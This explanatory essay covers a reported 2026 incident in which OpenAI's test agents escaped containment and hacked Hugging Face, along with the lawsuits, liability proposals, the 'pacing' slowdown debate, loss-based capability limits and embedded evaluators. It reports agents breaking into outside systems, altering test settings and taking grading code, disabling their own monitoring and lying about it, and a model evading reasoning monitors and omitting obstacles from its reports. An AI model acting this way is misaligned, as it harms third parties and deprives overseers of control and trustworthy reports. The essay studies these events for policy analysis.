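OpenAI also had reasons besides safety to delay going public. Ma notes that it was already leaning toward a delay in June, before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A main consideration then was the listing of Musk's rocket and AI company SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. Altman also said he wanted to "get our feet under us" before going public (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*). Slowing growth and large losses would make any company reluctant to publish quarterly results.

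The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which could put it back above Anthropic's latest private valuation. At the third quarter's rate of loss, $30 billion would last about eight months. OpenAI would then have to persuade investors again, most obviously with a new model.

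Competition also affected the timing of this round. According to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI wants to push its valuation above 1.4 trillion dollars*, OpenAI was hurrying by October to secure the money before Anthropic's stock market listing in November. OpenAI was therefore competing with Anthropic for capital, even if Altman felt no pressure to go public.

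## The Hugging Face break-in: whether an accident changes incentives

An accident could restrain an AI company where investors and directors haven't, by making carelessness expensive. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them, without being told to, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its models.

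OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Testers sometimes have to do this to find out what a model can do. But the models also ran on a system that OpenAI didn't monitor by default, according to The Decoder. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the attack. So OpenAI's protection was stronger where it had paying customers than where only outsiders were at risk, as one would expect if safety is partly an externality.

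### What the accident cost OpenAI

The investigation cost OpenAI little relative to its revenue. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) puts the computing cost at $4 million to $15 million, some of which OpenAI may have taken from its existing research budget. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI earns $15 million in a little over three hours.

Hugging Face didn't sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and a full record of what the agents had done. As of late July OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Delangue said that his startup of about 200 people had neither the legal resources nor the will to go to court (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging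 Face for $12.9 billion (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI is a major Nvidia customer, so a lawsuit from Hugging Face now looks even less likely.

On September 29, a New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. The group is not seeking damages. Its complaint relies partly on a California law, AB 316, that prevents a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit."

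Several state attorneys general, including Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI on August 4, and Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. On November 16 California sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation for public nuisance and unfair competition. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The allegations are unproven.

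California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*). The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counts as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe about $400,000 together. If the court instead counted each of the 17,000 events that Hugging Face reconstructed, they would owe $85 million, which is still less than a day of OpenAI's revenue. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and if the court counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians, the penalty would be $5 billion. California has also asked for court orders on how OpenAI tests and monitors its models, which could cost the company more than a small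 fine.

OpenAI objects that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Singling out OpenAI may be unfair, but penalizing the company that had the accident creates a better incentive than penalizing the whole industry, which would also hurt companies that had been careful.

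Customers don't seem to have punished OpenAI much. A company that uses ChatGPT to write software lost nothing when OpenAI's agents attacked someone else. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue nearly tripled from a year earlier, and in *DevDay 2026 Recap* it reported 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September. Revenue was then roughly flat for two months, but cheaper rivals and OpenAI's own price cuts could explain that as easily as the break-in.

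Investors had more reason to care. Forlini expected OpenAI's handling of the affair to affect the price of its planned stock market listing. Altman postponed the listing, but OpenAI soon sought private money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it evidently didn't expect the accident to deter investors.

Insurers were already wary before the accident. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the real figure was much lower. Small cover creates a weak incentive because it gives the insurer little reason to inspect a laboratory.

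OpenAI's staff reacted more strongly. One employee wrote publicly that he was "shaken up a bit" and hoped the company would make use of "the rare gift of a warning shot." By mid-August the heads of ethics and of safety systems had left, as had two other people who had led safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article doesn't give their reasons, but Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused some of its work. The staff's power to leave, which in 2023 had protected Altman from a board that wanted more control over him, may this time have pushed the company toward caution.

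In August OpenAI asked California to extend its AI safety law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing and to meet stricter security standards (Fortune, 2026). Such a law would impose the same costs on OpenAI's rivals. But legislators moved slowly, and by mid-November Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive AI bill that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported.

### What changed afterwards

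OpenAI's own precautions burdened it far more than the investigation did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. The company also isolated risky experiments from the internet and began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring is a continuing expense that adds about 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covers.

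The break-in wasn't the only cause of the pause. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had promised in 2023 to halt development of any model that reached that level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," according to Fortune (2026). It had a reputational reason to present the pause as foresight, but its promise may also have mattered. OpenAI kept that promise at least in part, while Anthropic, which had dropped its own in February, insisted that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

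OpenAI also had a selfish reason to improve containment. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) recounts, from OpenAI's own description, that on July 19 five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed the settings of a test and retrieved private grading code. A developer that can't trust its test results can't tell how good its models are, so companies will probably pay for this sort of safety whether or not anyone sues them.

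After OpenAI's disclosure, other developers began to look for similar incidents. Anthropic searched its records and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other systems. According to Axios, every major AI lab had reported a cyber incident by mid-August. These disclosures give outsiders new evidence, but they also make it harder for any single company to look unusually careless. In September, Amodei cited the break-in to argue that frontier developers should slow down together.

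Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI then canceled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown more deception and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

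OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. It also more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Under its new standards, OpenAI had stopped one model but released this successor, which was in some ways harder to check.

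### Warnings before and after July

The July break-in might not have happened if companies learned quickly from accidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May, and had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. *The New York Times* found that OpenAI's executives had also dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. The change came only after another company publicly described an attack.

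OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." Either poor monitoring kept OpenAI from discovering for months what its agents had done, or OpenAI knew and kept quiet.

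In October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied having done so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) adds that the company had no satisfying explanation. These cases count against the reforms more than most of the others OpenAI has disclosed, because most of the 19 it had published by October 16 dated from May or June, before the new rules. A rising number of disclosed cases can also mean that a company is looking harder for them.

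By mid-November OpenAI had made 27 incidents public, about a third of the number it admitted to California. The state accuses it of stonewalling and answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Some losses of control may have been trivial, so the gap doesn't prove concealment, but only OpenAI can currently tell which ones were trivial.

### Why damages fall short for the largest harms

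In principle, a company that must pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. This fails when the harm is greater than what the company is worth. Suppose OpenAI, valued at $1.4 trillion, considers an experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but OpenAI's owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $140 million. If a $500 million precaution would remove the danger, the public would want OpenAI to take it, but its shareholders wouldn't.

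Victims also have to prove who caused the harm. Hugging Face knew an autonomous system had attacked it, but didn't know at first which model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection from its own records. Cause would be harder to prove if a terrorist had used several AI models, a textbook and a laboratory supplier to make a virus. AB 316 removes one defense, but a developer can still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the damage. After a large enough catastrophe, there may also be no working court and nobody left to sue.

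The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes to make companies pay earlier. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues for three changes:

- Strict liability would make developers of dangerous AI pay for the harm it does even if they were careful, so victims wouldn't have to identify the precaution that a developer neglected.
- Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for risk in advance, through premiums that fall if it takes precautions.
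- Punitive damages in smaller cases would charge a company for the catastrophe that its conduct might have caused.

In the example above, OpenAI's shareholders ignore $860 million of the expected harm. Suppose the same experiment also has a 10 percent chance of a minor break-in that does $10 million of damage. A court could make up for the ignored harm by adding $8.6 billion to the award whenever such a break-in happened, since a tenth of that is $860 million. OpenAI would then have a reason to take the $500 million precaution, provided that the precaution also made minor break-ins less likely.

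Strict liability could deter useful work. American users value chatbots at far more than they pay, so a developer that paid for all the harm its AI caused but received only a small part of the benefit might build less than the public would want. Developers that American courts can reach would also pay more than their foreign rivals.

Insurers could not cover a $10 trillion loss. The broker Aon estimates that all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, held less than $1 trillion in capital in 2025. Insurers also lack the long record of accidents they use to price other risks. Still, requiring a laboratory to hold $10 billion of cover would give its insurers a financial reason to inspect it, as American nuclear operators began inspecting one another after the Three Mile Island accident.

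The punitive award is the most ambitious proposal and the hardest to apply. A court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one would be 860 times. Somebody would also have to sue, and Hugging Face chose to ask for computing power instead. A legislature could instead set large fines for near misses, which would not depend on a victim suing.

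Heavy penalties also give companies a reason to hide their accidents. OpenAI let METR spend six days at its offices and see more than a thousand records of what the agents did and thought. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account. METR acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its decisions about what to write. If each near miss could cost $8.6 billion, few companies would invite anyone. A law that punished near misses would have to punish concealment even more heavily, and give outside inspectors the right to enter without the company's consent.

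## The September 2026 proposal to slow frontier development together

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on September 12. He asked every frontier developer to slow the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. He calls this pacing. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had endorsed the idea, according to Axios's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (September 2026).

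Employees had asked for something similar in July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 staff of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. A few days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in protest (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

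The endorsements prove little by themselves, but Altman also promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI with employee-level access, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### Why slow down now

A 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development. Amodei thinks this made little sense then, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

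According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei also objected as late as January 2026 that a slowdown was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

Two developments changed his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.

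The other was the break-in. It did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for that figure, which is best read as an informed guess by someone who sees unreleased models.

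Amodei still worries about autocracies, and argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. He wants an extra year or two, but the best Chinese open-weight models trail the best American ones by only roughly four to eight months. The real lead may be longer because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, but Chinese companies may be holding models back too. If the lead is too short, the rest of the time has to come from export controls that hold China back, which Amodei supports, or from an agreement under which China slows down as well.

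In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that even two years would be too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require a deal with China. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations fail. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. The two disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, which current evidence doesn't settle.

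### From three steps to five principles

The September essay proposes three steps, which can overlap:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

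Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators could provide the assurance that a stag hunt requires by telling each company whether its rivals are holding back. The second step needs government support because competitors who agree to limit their output may break the law, and the slowdown has already led to an antitrust suit. That support was uncertain in September, when President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers of AI.

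On November 30, Amodei's sequel outlined a law with five principles:

- a duty to assess the risks of commercial models
- tests and audits
- evaluators inside each company
- a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, to rule out full recursive self-improvement
- a slower pace for frontier development as a whole

He wants this law to be a minimum. States could go further in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company that mainly wanted protection from lawsuits and strict states would have asked for a law that overrides stricter state laws and limits the liability of companies that comply.

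The speed limit, the most specific of the five, would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, contrasts this with the 14-day wait Anthropic adopted for itself. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment and a "first small step," and says it could grow over time. Anthropic has also voluntarily worked with embedded evaluators and postponed its next model's training from November to January.

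### What a waiting period would do

Suppose a company would need 180 days to build its next model with help from its old model, but only 90 days with help from the new model it has just finished. If it has to wait 90 days before using the new model, it does half the work at the old speed during the wait, then the other half in 45 days with the new model. The wait raises the total from 90 days to 135. If the new model could cut the whole job to 18 days, the same wait would raise the total from 18 days to 99.

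| Waiting period | New model doubles the speed of research | New model makes research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a 14-day wait hardly affects a company whose models moderately improve its research. The wait matters more if self-improvement takes off, because no generation of models can help build the next until the wait is over. This fits Amodei's stated purpose of preventing full recursive self-improvement, but the wait would do little about more ordinary fast progress.

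The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits under the proposed law would total 12 to 18 months, close to the time Amodei originally asked for. So the case for the speed limit depends heavily on a legislature passing the longer waits.

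A company could also evade the rule. Anthropic's commitment covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities," for 14 days after training, and bars its use in "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models." A less scrupulous company that adopted the same wording would have several options:

- It could put an unfinished version of the model to work before training officially ended.
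- It could argue that the model didn't advance the frontier, by choosing tests on which an older model did about as well.
- It could describe the research as safety work or product development.
- It could keep the model secret.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, address the problem of relabeled research for a related proposal, which would limit the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. They note that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some safety and product work, so that companies can use their remaining computers for it, but would count doubtful cases as capabilities research. This would restrict some harmless work, but companies could more easily relabel their research under a looser rule.

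### Models that never leave the company

Secrecy is the hardest kind of evasion to prevent. Laws that apply when a company releases a model don't cover one it keeps for itself, and the company can still use that model for research. It loses revenue by holding the model back, but it may be able to build the next one sooner.

Anthropic and OpenAI already have such models. The technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) identifies three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, in charts the company published in December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reports that many employees of both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable,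 while others want training to stop.

Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse by customers. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them, and internal use drives recursive self-improvement. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Rules that made release difficult but left internal use alone could push companies toward the more dangerous option. A speed limit therefore has to cover internal models, and somebody outside the company has to know that they exist.

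### What to measure

A limit on capabilities needs a number that companies can't easily manipulate. Governments have often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. It is fairly easy to define, and it is difficult to hide because training requires a lot of expensive chips.

But compute has become a poor guide to how capable a model is. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold California's 2025 AI safety law uses to define a frontier model. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate,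 after two years a company under a fixed compute limit could train a model that would previously have needed about 36 times as much compute.

Pachocki proposed a different number, pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how well it does this, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate," and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 40 percent gives a loss of 0.92, and 50 percent gives 0.69. The pretraining loss is the average over all tokens.

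On November 22, Pachocki (2026) published the loss values of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, even though they help competitors see where the company stands. He expects new "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone, a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

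Pachocki's limit lets a company continue only after a safety advance, whereas Amodei's waiting period lets it continue once enough days have passed, even if it has learned nothing about safety. Pachocki's condition is better if the companies can agree on what counts as a safety advance. He left the first limit and its milestone for the industry to settle.

Kaplan answered on December 4. He shared Anthropic's own loss curve "in kind," but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

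| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. It might also have encouraged companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

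The companies' per-token losses aren't comparable either. Suppose one company's software splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and another's splits it into 1,250. If both models predict the whole passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, the first has a loss of 0.90 per token and the second 0.72. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to a common limit than they were. This is the easiest problem to fix, because an outside body could test every model on the same text and divide the total loss by the number of characters.

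Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Thomas Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a company could train an excellent model never to write the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. They therefore want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company has hidden.

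They also worry that, while the limit held, companies could keep discovering better algorithms without using them in a large model. If the limit were lifted, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without it. The unused discoveries could also leak to a rival that had never accepted the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support Pachocki's proposal because it would gain some time and give the industry a standard to improve, but they would like it more if it also restricted research on algorithms.

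Kaplan prefers to combine three measures: a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together they track the actual dangers more closely than loss does, but they are harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. A company can fully measure a finished model's capabilities only once the model exists, whereas it can use loss to forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training.

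The two companies are closer than the argument suggests. Pachocki listed the neglect of later training as a problem with his proposal, and Kaplan wants companies to keep sharing their losses. They disagree about which number to rely on most. Their exchange is a modest example of rivals cooperating, since OpenAI published sensitive data and Anthropic followed within two weeks. Google had not done so by the end of November, when Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called on it and Anthropic to publish theirs.

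### Evaluators inside the companies

Any of these limits would need someone to check the numbers. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. It is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

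On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and gets the access its assessment needs. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026).

| Evaluator and company | Task | Publication |
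|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks with employee-like access | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent, subject to OpenAI's general rules |
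| Goodfire at OpenAI | Examine the inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; publishes some of what it learns |

Under an unusual rule in Apollo's agreement, Apollo can publish important information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

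Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessors as credible choices but thinks OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Unlike an employee, an assessor with a fixed scope may have to ask permission to follow up an unexpected discovery. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. OpenAI describes the arrangement as a first phase, so it may still widen access.

METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them.

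Anthropic's reason is plausible, and in a race it may be a good one, since publishing research methods could speed up everyone. An evaluator can partly solve this problem by seeing the secrets without passing them on. But the public then has to trust METR's judgment of evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR deserves so much trust, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison with banks is weakest on authority, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Amodei's proposed law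 would remove that weakness if it gave evaluators a legal right of access.

### Who would gain from a slower race

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge has some force against testing and auditing requirements, which cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would restrict only companies that advance the frontier, so a startup with a less capable model could ignore it.

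Whether a slowdown helps the leading companies depends on its form. If every company works at half speed, a rival that was six months behind needs a year to make up the same ground, so the leader's position is safer. Amodei has this kind of outcome in mind when he writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. A fixed limit on capabilities shrinks the lead, because the leader has to stop at the limit while the others catch up. This is fairer to competitors, but it could be more dangerous later. If the limit were lifted when all the companies were level and each held unused discoveries, they would resume in the situation where the race models predict the least caution.

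Amodei's call for a law answers much of Karpf's objection that companies shouldn't police themselves. But the companies would still supply most of the expertise, data and proposed limits, so legislators would need their own experts to judge whether a limit would work or merely suit the companies.

Anthropic can persuade rivals to match its practices, but Mowshowitz makes the more basic complaint that those practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Fourteen days is also hard to defend as a proportionate response to a danger that Amodei himself expects to become severe within a year. The better defense is that Anthropic can keep a small promise while its rivals make none, and this may help a legislature see that a larger promise is possible.

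### What had slowed by December

Three months after the essay, the clearest delays were to releases and to the start of one training run. OpenAI had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, though it launched a successor in November. Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.

The measurements of capability showed no slowdown. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.90 to 0.70 would have taken nine years at the old rate but takes about 15 months at the new one. But OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be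 an artifact of the measurement. Much of the acceleration also came before September, so it is weak evidence about whether the essay had any effect.

Anthropic's internal models are more recent evidence. The strongest dates from November, two months after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and was a large improvement on anything the company had released. That month, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had reached its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic postponed a training run too late to affect any of these figures, and that run could still begin in January.

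## The antitrust suit over the slowdown

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI), accusing them of agreeing to slow down AI development. American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors, and courts are especially hostile to those that limit output. Cooperation that could make an AI race safer may therefore be illegal, at least when companies arrange it among themselves.

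### What the subscribers allege

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They hope to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages, which are three times any loss they prove.

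The plaintiffs' case rests almost entirely on public statements, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, and the endorsements by Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs take as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. They take Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver as proof of intent.

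The claimed harm is that subscribers get less for their money if models improve more slowly. Suppose 30 million people pay $20 a month, and a court decides that the slowdown made each subscription worth $1 a month less. A year's losses would be $360 million, or $1.08 billion once the damages are tripled. Each company in an illegal agreement is liable for the full sum.

According to Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of companies agreeing privately on restraint. They accept that a company may decide on its own to slow down, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

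The plaintiffs may struggle to prove a loss, because measurements of AI capability showed no slowdown by December. Evidence that the companies' endorsements changed nothing would help the companies in court but embarrass them publicly.

The four companies didn't immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the suit. In late September the case was at its opening stage, with no ruling on any claim. Defendants in antitrust cases usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the suit, and here they can argue that nobody agreed to anything specific.

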